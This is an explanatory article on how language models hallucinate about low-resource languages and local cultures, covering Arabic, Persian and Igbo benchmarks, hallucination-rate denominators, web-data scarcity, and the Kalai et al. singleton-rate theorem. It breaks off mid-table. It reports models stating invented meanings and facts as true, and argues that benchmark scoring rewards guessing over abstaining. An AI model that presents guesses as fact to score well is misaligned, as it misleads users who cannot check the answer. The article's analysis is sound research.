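# Hallucination by language models about low-resource languages and local cultures

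## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is measured

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words come next. These models sometimes state invented facts as if they were true, which researchers call hallucination. This can happen in any language and on any subject, but it is a particular worry for languages with little written text online and for the customs and sayings of a single community, because a model has had less to learn from and fewer readers can catch the mistakes.

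*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions. One question asked what someone means by "Redden your eyes, puff your cheeks, and hold your hands," a proverb that advises people to hold back their anger and not rush to punish. Allam, a model built for Arabic, invented a meaning and stated it as fact, replying that the proverb was a popular expression meaning "he helped or served me". Fanar, another Arabic model, replied that it means you are angry, which is partly right but leaves out the advice to show restraint.

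Developers build such models in two stages. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting each next word. OpenAI (2025), in *Why language models hallucinate*, stressed that this text has no labels for true and false and provides only examples of fluent language. A model can learn spelling from enough text because spelling follows patterns, unlike a fact such as a pet's birthday. In post-training, developers train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and often to hallucinate less. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can then recall from its weights, without looking anything up. When it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it can still produce a well-formed sentence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests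 encourage models to guess in such cases, because they reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know".

### Hallucinations, admitted doubt and abstentions

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in London has made a false statement. "Unsupported" usually means unsupported by a text that the user supplied, as when a summary of an article contains a claim that is not in the article. Kalai and colleagues mention a rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a model that repeats a false stereotype about a people from its training data has not hallucinated, although it has under the first definition.

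To count as a hallucination, a wrong answer must also be presented as fact. Under the rules that Alansari and Luqman gave their annotators, every hallucination is an error, but a wrong answer given with hesitation or an admission of ignorance is only an error. If Allam had replied that it was unsure but the proverb might be about help, the same wrong meaning would not have been labelled a hallucination. A reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know is an abstention, which is not a hallucination either. Deciding whether an answer is presented as fact takes some judgement. The annotators had to count phrases such as "many people believe" as hallucination, presumably because attributing a falsehood to other people still passes it on without expressing doubt. OpenAI treats the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, with no separate class for wrong answers that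 the model hedged.

A model can get a saying wrong by inventing one or by giving a real one that means something else. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, gave models a meaning and asked for an idiom that expresses it. For "someone who considers themselves superior to others", one output was "a mouse in a haystack", which they labelled hallucinated because it is not a Persian idiom. For a firm decision never to repeat a mistake, another output was "to break a vow", which they labelled incorrect because it is a real expression with nearly the opposite meaning. The distinction helps identify what a model lacks, but both errors misinform a learner of Persian who trusts the answer, so a rate that counts only invented idioms will understate how often such a learner is misinformed.

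A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test belongs in another category, because the model has chosen a statement that somebody else wrote and has made nothing up. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their earlier survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that fabrication is less likely when a task confines the model to set options. A right answer, however, is also rather weak evidence of knowledge. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions on the culture of the Igbo, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. They posed all the questions with four options, then posed a sample of 59 without options, so that the model had to explain the matter in two to four sentences. With options, and in English, LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0%. Without options, native judges found a severe lack of cultural knowledge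 in most of the eight models, even in English.

Multiple-choice scores can also count empty replies as wrong answers. In the same experiment, GPT-OSS 20B returned an empty reply to 11,826 of 19,536 multiple-choice prompts (about 61%), often because its internal reasoning had used up the permitted length. Uzor and colleagues could not run the model again and scored the blanks as incorrect. This is a defensible way to compute accuracy, but it would be a very poor way to count hallucinations, because an empty reply contains no statement that could be false.

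Even among open questions, the wording affects the measured hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) consists of questions about concepts that do not exist, so the right response is to say so or abstain. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what such a concept means and in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. A question about meaning assumes that the concept exists, and the models often accepted that assumption.

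### Low-resource languages, long-tail facts and local culture

Discussions of this subject often merge three ideas. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. A long-tail fact appears only a few times in the training data, whatever the language. Culturally specific knowledge concerns customs, beliefs, sayings, places or texts, and is common inside one community but rare outside it.

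Bengali is the standard example of a "low-resource" language that is not small. *From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has over 250 million speakers, ranking seventh in the world, but is short of computational resources and linguistic tools. Researchers disagree about what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that study such languages and found definitions based on money and politics, the number of speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in the technology. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task. A shortage of ordinary text is more relevant to hallucination, since pretraining needs no labels.

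Researchers apply the label "low-resource" very broadly. The polemic *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that use it for Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Dutch and Finnish as well as Bengali, and objects that for languages with millions of speakers the material exists and only needs to be collected. That is a fair complaint about researchers' habits, but it does not help a model that developers have already trained without the material.

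A question can involve a low-resource language, a long-tail fact or local culture without involving the other two. The birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is a long-tail fact in English, the language with the most text, and has nothing to do with local culture. A chatbot gave three different dates for it, all wrong. The capital of France is a widely documented fact even when someone asks for it in Igbo. What a family reads into a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts is ordinary knowledge among the Igbo, and a question about it is culturally specific even in English. Sometimes two of the three occur together. One *HalluScore* question asks for the Bahraini name of a medium-sized Shaari fish, which is local and probably very rare in text, but the question is in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers.

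Chowdhury and colleagues come close to separating the three by experiment. They took 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia, had a model write a question for each, and put the questions to six models in Bengali to keep the language fixed. Accuracy rose with the number of monthly views of a term's page, a rough stand-in for how much people write about it. Accuracy was also lower on cultural topics than on others, but it varied among them. GPT-4o found the right term for 51.5% of the questions on food but only 24.0% of those on entertainment. Food did better than most of the non-cultural categories, so being local does not by itself make a topic too hard for a model.

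If the cultural terms also drew fewer page views, part of the cultural gap reflects their obscurity. The scoring accepted an answer only if it contained the exact term, so it counted abstentions and correct paraphrases as failures. The hallucination rate therefore can't be calculated by subtracting these accuracy figures from 100.

### What the rate is a share of

Published studies calculate hallucination rates with different denominators. The three common ones are all answers, including abstentions; attempted answers only; and tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

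The first two are easiest to compare on OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that sorts each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a good model as one that answers as many questions as it can while keeping the number of wrong answers low. In results OpenAI published in 2025, its gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Both models are out of date and serve here only as an illustration.

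| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini ahead of the newer model, 24% to 22%, but o4-mini gives false answers to almost three times as many of the questions. When only attempted questions are counted, the gap in error rates shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 22, and more than half of the newer model's answers are false. The error rate over all questions measures how often a user who asks a question will get a falsehood. The rate over attempted questions measures how far to trust an answer already given, which is probably what matters to someone asking about a ritual they cannot check.

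The bottom row of the table uses the definition in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions. It divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. The result measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Because the calculation leaves out fully correct answers, the rate is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a "hallucination rate" of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower accuracy of 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, or about 22% of all questions.

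Abstention accounts for much of the difference between models on any of these measures. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of questions accurately, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. Counting only attempted answers, the rates were roughly 44% and 60%. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate simply from declining to answer, which makes the rate hard to interpret without the abstention rate. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions on the same benchmark. On *PhantomBench*, the models that most often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

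A hallucination rate also depends on which questions are counted. Alansari and Luqman report hallucinations as a share of all responses, but they chose questions likely to provoke them. From a pool of 1,153, they discarded every question on which two or fewer of the 17 models hallucinated, leaving 327. They then wrote 500 more aimed at the weaknesses they had seen. The resulting rates can be used to rank models, but not to estimate how often an Arabic speaker would encounter a hallucination in everyday use.

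Tokens come in when answers run to paragraphs, since a long answer can be mostly right and wrong in two places. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, divide the hallucinated tokens by all the tokens a model generated. No one can label that much text by hand in 30 languages, so they trained a detector and corrected its count for its known mistakes:

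rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector flags, and N is the total number of tokens. P, the precision, is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated. R, the recall, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 tokens out of 10,000, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. About 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated, and they make up 80% of all hallucinated tokens, so the estimated total is 750 tokens, or 7.5%. Dividing by N matters because models wrote longer answers in the languages they handle better, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total without having a higher rate.

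The same answers can yield very different hallucination rates depending on whether the rate counts hallucinated tokens or answers that contain at least one. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave models Wikipedia passages to answer questions about, and used a detector to mark tokens that the passages did not support. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B in Icelandic, the detector marked 36% of tokens, but 60% of answers contained at least one marked token. In Danish, the figures were 17% and 52%. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks best. In Icelandic, one of the larger models had the lowest rate by token (15%), while another had the lowest by answer (18%).

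Both measures can be distorted in low-resource languages. The software that splits text into tokens is trained mostly on high-resource languages, so it cuts unfamiliar words into more pieces, and Thoresen and Smart warn that this may inflate token rates. The extra pieces add to both the hallucinated tokens and the total, so the rate rises only if wrong words are split more than correct ones, which is plausible for rare names. Splitting affects the count by answer more directly. If a detector wrongly flags one token in a hundred, independently each time, a correct answer of 10 tokens has about a 10% chance of being counted as hallucinated, and the same answer split into 30 tokens has a 26% chance.

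## What training data lack for small languages and local cultures

Some of a language model's errors about small languages and local customs originate in its training data. The text may be scarce, split among several spellings and scripts, or produced by outsiders and machines, and some knowledge is missing from it entirely. Most of the evidence for these problems comes from counts of text rather than tests of models, so the link between a gap in the data and a wrong answer is often an inference.

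### Scarcity

Developers take much of their training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive for August 2026 contains 2.14 billion pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report that software compiled from the crawl's official statistics, lists 122 language codes with less than 0.1% of the pages each. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. That is roughly 270,000 pages in Gujarati, or one for every 240 native speakers, and 100,000 in Amharic, or one for every 360. The figure of 1.7 billion in the report's title is much less reliable than the page shares, because the software could trace the number of speakers for only 7 of the 122 codes.

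The shares also depend on a program that guesses the language of each page. According to Common Crawl, the program can identify 160 languages, and each page is counted under its first guess. A page in one of the thousands of other languages gets the wrong label or none. Kashmiri is on the program's list but has a share of 0.0000%, which means fewer than about 1,100 pages, yet the Kashmiri Wikipedia alone has more than 11,000 articles. Either the crawl missed most of them or the program labeled them as another language. A developer who sorts training text with such a program may discard pages in a language that has few to begin with. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a new test of these programs on web text in 109 languages.

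Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs (2026) puts English at 49.7% of the websites whose language it knows, ahead of Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. In *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites and says earlier methods are strongly biased towards English. Sites in several languages probably explain much of the difference. According to OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, the most visited sites have an average of three language versions each. If all of these sites had an English version, English would make up a third of the versions, but a method that assigned each site a single language could put English at 100%. The dispute hardly matters for small languages, because even 22% is more than a thousand times Gujarati's share of Common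 Crawl, although the two samples differ.

Wikipedia is another common source of training text. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* counted over 66 million articles in 342 languages in December 2025, about 7 million of them in English. The figures below for individual language editions come from Meta-Wiki's *List of Wikipedias* in 2026. An active user is a registered user who made at least one edit in the past thirty days.

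| Edition | Articles | Share of about 66 million | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,217,911 | 11% | 250,730 | 29 |
| Cebuano | 6,115,368 | 9% | 210 | 29,000 |
| German | 3,140,453 | 5% | 32,882 | 96 |
| Waray | 1,266,927 | 2% | 74 | 17,000 |
| Bengali | 189,904 | 0.3% | 1,890 | 100 |
| Hindi | 170,699 | 0.3% | 876 | 195 |
| Igbo | 48,132 | 0.07% | 134 | 359 |
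| Gujarati | 30,896 | 0.05% | 91 | 340 |
| Amharic | 15,708 | 0.02% | 65 | 242 |

Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, automatically generated a large part of the Wikipedia editions in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines. Both editions owe their rank by article count to this program, so the count is a poor guide to how much a community has written about itself.

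An article can also exist but leave out the fact someone needs. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) matched statements from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, with passages in 316 Wikipedia editions. Five languages supplied 63.4% of the passages, while the bottom 200 supplied only 2.7%. When a statement's subject had a page, the software found a matching passage 79% of the time in high-resource languages and 36% in low-resource ones. Part of that gap arose because the software missed more of what the low-resource pages contained, but many of those pages probably also contain less information.

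The Bengali test described earlier, in which accuracy rose with the page views of a term, suggests that models make more mistakes where text is scarce. The results of *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern less neatly. The researchers put 900 questions about award-winning research papers on language technology to 16 models in nine languages, and native speakers judged over 7,000 answers for factual errors and fluency. The main problem was factual errors in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, but poor fluency in Gujarati and Telugu.

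Sinha and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is both fluent and false. By that definition, a shortage of training text could lower the hallucination rate even as the answers get worse, because garbled false answers aren't counted. However, the models and questions differed between languages, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation.

They also checked whether models hallucinated less about more frequently cited papers, and found no significant difference in any language. This is limited evidence against a simple link between fame and accuracy, because every paper had won an award and none was truly obscure. Even a much-cited paper may also contain details that nobody repeats, and the questions could ask about those.

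### Fragmentation

The texts that do exist may be hard for a computer to link because they can write the same name in different ways. Punjabi speakers write Punjabi in two scripts, Gurmukhi in India and Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script, in Pakistan. The eighteenth-century poet Waris Shah, who wrote the romance *Heer*, is ਵਾਰਿਸ ਸ਼ਾਹ in Gurmukhi and وارث شاہ in Shahmukhi. In Latin letters, he is Waris Shah or Varis Shah, and his poem is *Heer* or *Hir*. Someone who transliterated the Shahmukhi by Arabic rules would get "Warith", because the last letter of his first name stands for "th" in Arabic and "s" in Punjabi.

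Suppose twelve texts in the training data give Waris Shah's birthplace, Jandiala Sher Khan. Five write his name in Gurmukhi, four in Shahmukhi, two as "Waris Shah" and one as "Varis Shah". A reader who knows both scripts has twelve reports of one fact, but a model starts with four strings of tokens, each with at most five reports. It can learn that the strings name one man from texts that put them side by side, such as an encyclopedia article that opens with his name in both scripts. If it has seen too few of those texts, it may not use the other seven reports when answering a question in Gurmukhi, and may instead give a better-known city such as Lahore.

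A model that had learned to overlook small differences between names could make the opposite mistake. It could confuse the poet with Waris Ali Shah, a nineteenth-century Sufi whose tomb is at Dewa in northern India, and give Dewa as the poet's burial place.

Wikipedia has separate editions for some scripts, varieties and spelling systems of the same language. Meta-Wiki lists 59,640 articles in the Gurmukhi edition of Punjabi and 75,685 in the Shahmukhi edition, with 112 and 66 active users respectively. Kurdish has separate editions for two of its main varieties, and Belarusian has two for rival spelling systems. When volunteers write the same article in both editions, they add text but no new facts, and each edition has fewer people to correct it. Dialect divides the material further. Arabic has an enormous amount of text, but most of it is in the standard written language, which is of little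 use for learning local words such as the Bahraini name for a Shaari fish.

Fragmentation causes trouble for simpler software. Shen and colleagues estimated that their matching program missed 17% of facts in the best-resourced group of languages and 36% in the worst-resourced. Common reasons were unexpected wording, information boxes with fields the program could not interpret, and names without a link to identify them. A language model does not rely on such fixed rules and may connect mentions that the program could not. The figures show that the text of small editions is harder to link together. It is reasonable to infer that models give more wrong answers as a result, and someone could test this by varying only the script or spelling of a name in a question.

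### Knowledge that never reaches the web

Much local knowledge is oral. People learn how to conduct a wedding or what a proverb implies by watching and listening, and have no reason to write down what everyone around them knows. The training data may therefore have no answer to a question that seems easy to the person asking it.

Some speakers cannot type their language. Until a phone can display it properly, they will tend to message each other in another one. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization*, a white paper from Stanford University's institute HAI, describes work on scripts and basic software as an early stage, before people can transcribe speech and collect data on a large scale.

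A language model can fail to recognize that a language even exists. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, reported that a popular AI model had called Fon "a fictional language", and the reporter got the same result. Millions of people speak Fon in Benin and neighbouring countries. A shortage of text is the most likely cause, but that is a guess without seeing the model's training data. Fon now has a Wikipedia edition with 4,645 articles.

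Communities also deliberately withhold some knowledge. Some Aboriginal communities in Australia restrict particular songs, designs and ceremonies to people of one gender or to those who have passed a certain stage of initiation. When an outsider asks about such a ceremony, a model should usually decline to answer. But its training data may well include enough about ceremonies in general for it to generate a convincing account instead, and the people who could correct that account may not be free to do so. Collecting more data will not close this gap unless the community decides to share, so any remedy depends partly on who controls the data.

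A model can learn enough about a local custom to recognise the right answer and still be unable to produce it, as the gap between multiple-choice and open answers in the Igbo test suggests. Guesswork and clues in the options may account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it. A wrong answer about a custom is therefore not always proof that the custom is missing from the data.

### Descriptions by outsiders

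Missionaries, colonial officials, travellers and foreign scholars may have written much of the existing text about a culture, usually in a dominant language. A visitor may have reported a ritual seen in one town as the custom of a whole people, or described in the present tense a practice that died out a century ago. If a model learns from ten pages that repeat the visitor's account and one by a local writer, it is likely to reproduce the visitor's version.

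Translated texts can bring an outside view of a culture into its own language. In Yoruba religion, Èṣù is a trickster and a messenger between gods and humans, but Yoruba Bibles use his name for the devil. The Bible is among the longest texts available in many small languages, so a model could easily learn to identify Èṣù as the devil, even when asked about Yoruba religion. A writer's origin doesn't reliably show whether a text has this problem, since Samuel Ajayi Crowther, the best-known early translator of the Yoruba Bible, was himself Yoruba.

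The available numbers measure this fault only indirectly. Among the subjects in FactNet that have a location, Shen and colleagues found 52% in Europe and North America, 17% in East Asia and 8% in South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live. These figures measure which places Wikipedia covers, but not who wrote about them. Pew Research Center reports that 45% of Wikipedia's active users contribute to the English edition, and many of them write about their own surroundings in India, Nigeria or the Philippines. An Igbo editor may have written an English article on Igbo customs, for example. To measure how outside description affects models, researchers would have to compare the models' answers with what insiders and outsiders had each written about the same custom.

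### Machine-made text and the feedback loop

Machines now produce a lot of the text in small languages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences from the web that had a translation in at least one other language. Of these translated sentences, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Few website owners would pay people to translate a page into eight languages, so machine translation is the obvious explanation.

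The sentences that appeared in many languages were also simpler. English sentences with a single translation averaged 104 characters, while those in eight or more languages averaged 60. Even a perfect Igbo translation of an English page about phone cases would teach a model nothing about Igbo culture, such as the role of kola nuts, though it might teach the model some Igbo. If the translation is poor, the model also learns bad Igbo.

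Nonsense can accumulate in a small-language Wikipedia when hardly anyone checks it, as happened in the Greenlandic edition. Roughly 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. A member of Wikipedia's Language Committee, in a statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, said that most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental translation programs and later AI tools such as Google Translate, which frequently produced nonsense. The edition closed in September 2025.

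Such pages can set off a feedback loop. A developer trains a translation program or chatbot on the little text that a language has, and the resulting system makes mistakes. Someone who can't read the language well pastes its output into Wikipedia or another website. A crawler collects the page, and the next developer trains on it as if a native speaker had written it. The new model repeats the mistakes, and its output goes online too. Small languages are more vulnerable to this because they have fewer pages online. Ten thousand machine-written pages would be a negligible share of the hundreds of millions in English, but they would make up about 9% of the Amharic in a crawl like the one of August 2026.

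The damage depends on how a machine wrote the text. Lsjbot fills in articles from databases of places and species, so its Cebuano is repetitive, but its facts are about as accurate as the databases. Bad machine translation may garble true statements, which harms a model's grasp of the language and sometimes its facts. A chatbot can write a fluent article about a festival that never took place. Such invented text is probably the worst for hallucination, because neither a spelling check nor a fluency test would catch it.

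To measure how many wrong answers the loop causes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the machine-written pages and compare their errors. The sentence counts and the Greenlandic case do not provide that measurement. Closing a Wikipedia edition does not undo the loop, since copies of its pages may survive in older crawls and in datasets developers have already downloaded.

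## Why facts seen rarely in training lead to guesses

Gaps in the training data explain why a model lacks information about a local custom, but not why it makes one up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to produce the kinds of statements people write, even when it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. They support this claim with a theorem, while their other claim, that common tests encourage guessing, rests on an argument about incentives.

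### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must treat them as likely. But a sentence like this that the model generates itself will almost certainly be false, because no rule connects a particular woman to a particular sandwich. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

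The proof relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as the training text does. If one training sentence in a thousand gives somebody's birthday, a calibrated model will also give a birthday in about one sentence in a thousand, including for people whose birthdays it never saw.

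The proof also needs an estimate of how many facts the training data lack. Suppose a visitor to a town writes down every proverb she hears, and 30 of her first 100 entries are proverbs she has heard only once. The chance that the next proverb will be new to her is then about 30%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a new example would state a fact missing from the data.

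### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can abstain. Their proof uses the language model as a judge of statements. Half of the statements it judges are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Leaving questions aside for simplicity, they prove that

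error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, which adds directly to the model's errors. The judge can also reject a true statement. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as much total probability as the training distribution does, but each gets at most 1/E. If V is much smaller than E, the true statements can account for little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

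A judge that does no better than a coin toss is wrong half the time, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100% for the model. This is about right for a birthday the model has never seen, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The judge seldom errs about spelling, so the formula gives no reason to expect many spelling mistakes from the model.

### The singleton rate

Now suppose there are N training examples, each consisting of a question and a reply. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, ignoring examples that abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible answers and independently of all other questions. They also assume that the training data contain no errors. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

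error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. The error rate is the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are wrong when each question comes up as often as it does in the training data. A test of only obscure questions would produce a higher rate.

The errors counted in the proof are on facts that never appeared in training. The singletons, which the model may get right, are used only to estimate how common those unseen facts are. To show that the bound is nearly as high as it can be, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated program that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses at random on the rest. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N, where E is now the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

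Two invented collections of birthdays show how the formulas work. Each has 100 million examples, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero.

- In the first collection, 5 million people appear once and another 5 million appear 19 times each. Half of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is only 5%, because it is a share of examples. The error rate of any calibrated model is at least 3.0%, and the memorising program's is at most 5.1%.
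- In the second, 40 million people appear once and 20 million appear three times each, which gives a singleton rate of 40%. The error rate is at least 38.0%, and the memorising program's is at most 40.0%.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that, in simulations, Miao and Kearns varied how much of a training set was new and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

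### Whether the bound works for a small corpus

The correction terms matter much more when there is little text, because the term with N in it grows quickly as the corpus shrinks. The term 2/E does not depend on corpus size. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, the corresponding term was 300/364, or 82 points, which made that bound practically useless for birthdays. The table again assumes perfect calibration.

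| Training examples | Size correction (percentage points) | Minimum error rate if 5% are singletons | Minimum error rate if 40% are singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none | none |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none | 6.5% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | none | 27.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 0.3% | 35.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 3.0% | 38.0% |

"None" means that the formula gives a negative lower bound on the error rate, which is uninformative because every model satisfies it. With 5% singletons, the bound is positive only if there are almost 9 million examples, while with 40% about 67,000 are enough. The August 2026 crawl has roughly 100,000 pages in Amharic. If each page counted as one example, the singleton rate would have to exceed 33% before the theorem guaranteed any errors. This is only an illustration, because real pages contain many facts and developers use more than one crawl. A developer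 who trains on all languages together has a far larger N, but the bound then applies to the error rate over all questions, and very few of those are about Ethiopian customs.

A model trained on a small corpus may make many errors even when the bound is zero. The correction allows for chance in which facts appear in the corpus, and the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) overstates it by replacing several terms with simpler, larger ones. Restoring the original terms reduces the correction for 10,000 examples from 90 points to about 25, which is enough to guarantee an error rate of at least about 14% for the corpus with 40% singletons. Averaged over many possible samples, the share of examples that appear once differs from the probability of a missing fact by at most 1/N, or 0.01 points for 10,000 examples. The singleton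 rate is therefore a sensible estimate for a small language even where the theorem guarantees nothing.

### How well the theorem fits culture

The assumption that answers follow no pattern is false for many cultural facts. Among the Akan of Ghana, a boy born on a Friday is traditionally named Kofi. A model that has learned this rule can give the right name for a boy who appears in no text. If half of the missing facts in the 40% corpus followed rules that the model had learned, its error rate would be about 20% instead of 40%.

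A model can also make mistakes by applying a pattern where it does not hold. In Ethiopia, a person's second name is usually the father's first name, so by custom the second name of the runner Haile Gebrselassie's daughter is Haile. A model that applied the European custom of family names would answer Gebrselassie. It would probably give this answer every time and with high confidence, unlike the chatbot that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The theorem does not cover this kind of mistake, which may well be common when a small culture differs from a large one that the model knows better.

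The theorem's other assumptions fit some questions better than others. A proverb has countless possible wrong meanings, so the term 2/E is negligible. But a single yes/no question in the set reduces E to 1, and the term then subtracts 200 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one written form. When a model cannot connect different spellings, such as those of Waris Shah's name, one repeated fact can become several singletons, so this variation probably raises the effective singleton rate.

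The assumption that training data contains no errors is the least realistic one for culture. A repeated error, such as identifying Èṣù with the devil, does not add to the singleton rate but still leads to wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models reproduce errors in their training data and say that this can only push the error rate above their bound.

Models can also get facts wrong that appear often in training. Kalai and Vempala point out that books and articles usually appear in many lists and catalogues, so there is no statistical need for models to invent references, yet they are notorious for doing so. The likely reason is that a model stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model could also get a folk tale wrong even if dozens of anthologies have printed it.

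A model can escape the bound by abstaining. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because the training text answers questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that every system must hallucinate. Their example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to anything else.

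Calibration in this technical sense concerns how often a model produces particular statements. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure is not calibrated in the technical sense, but it may still be calibrated in the usual sense.

### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and it has reduced hallucinations considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would reduce them further if the usual tests did not penalise abstention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The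 tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about local customs. Each knows 40 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing any of the others correctly. The model that guesses gets about 46 right and 54 wrong. The model that abstains gets 40 right and none wrong, but ranks lower when only correct answers are counted.

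The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. If it has a 60% chance of being right about a proverb's meaning, it should answer at a threshold of 50%, where answering would earn 0.2 points on average, but abstain at 75%, where answering would lose 0.6. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly penalised wrong answers. The two imaginary models would score as follows.

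| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
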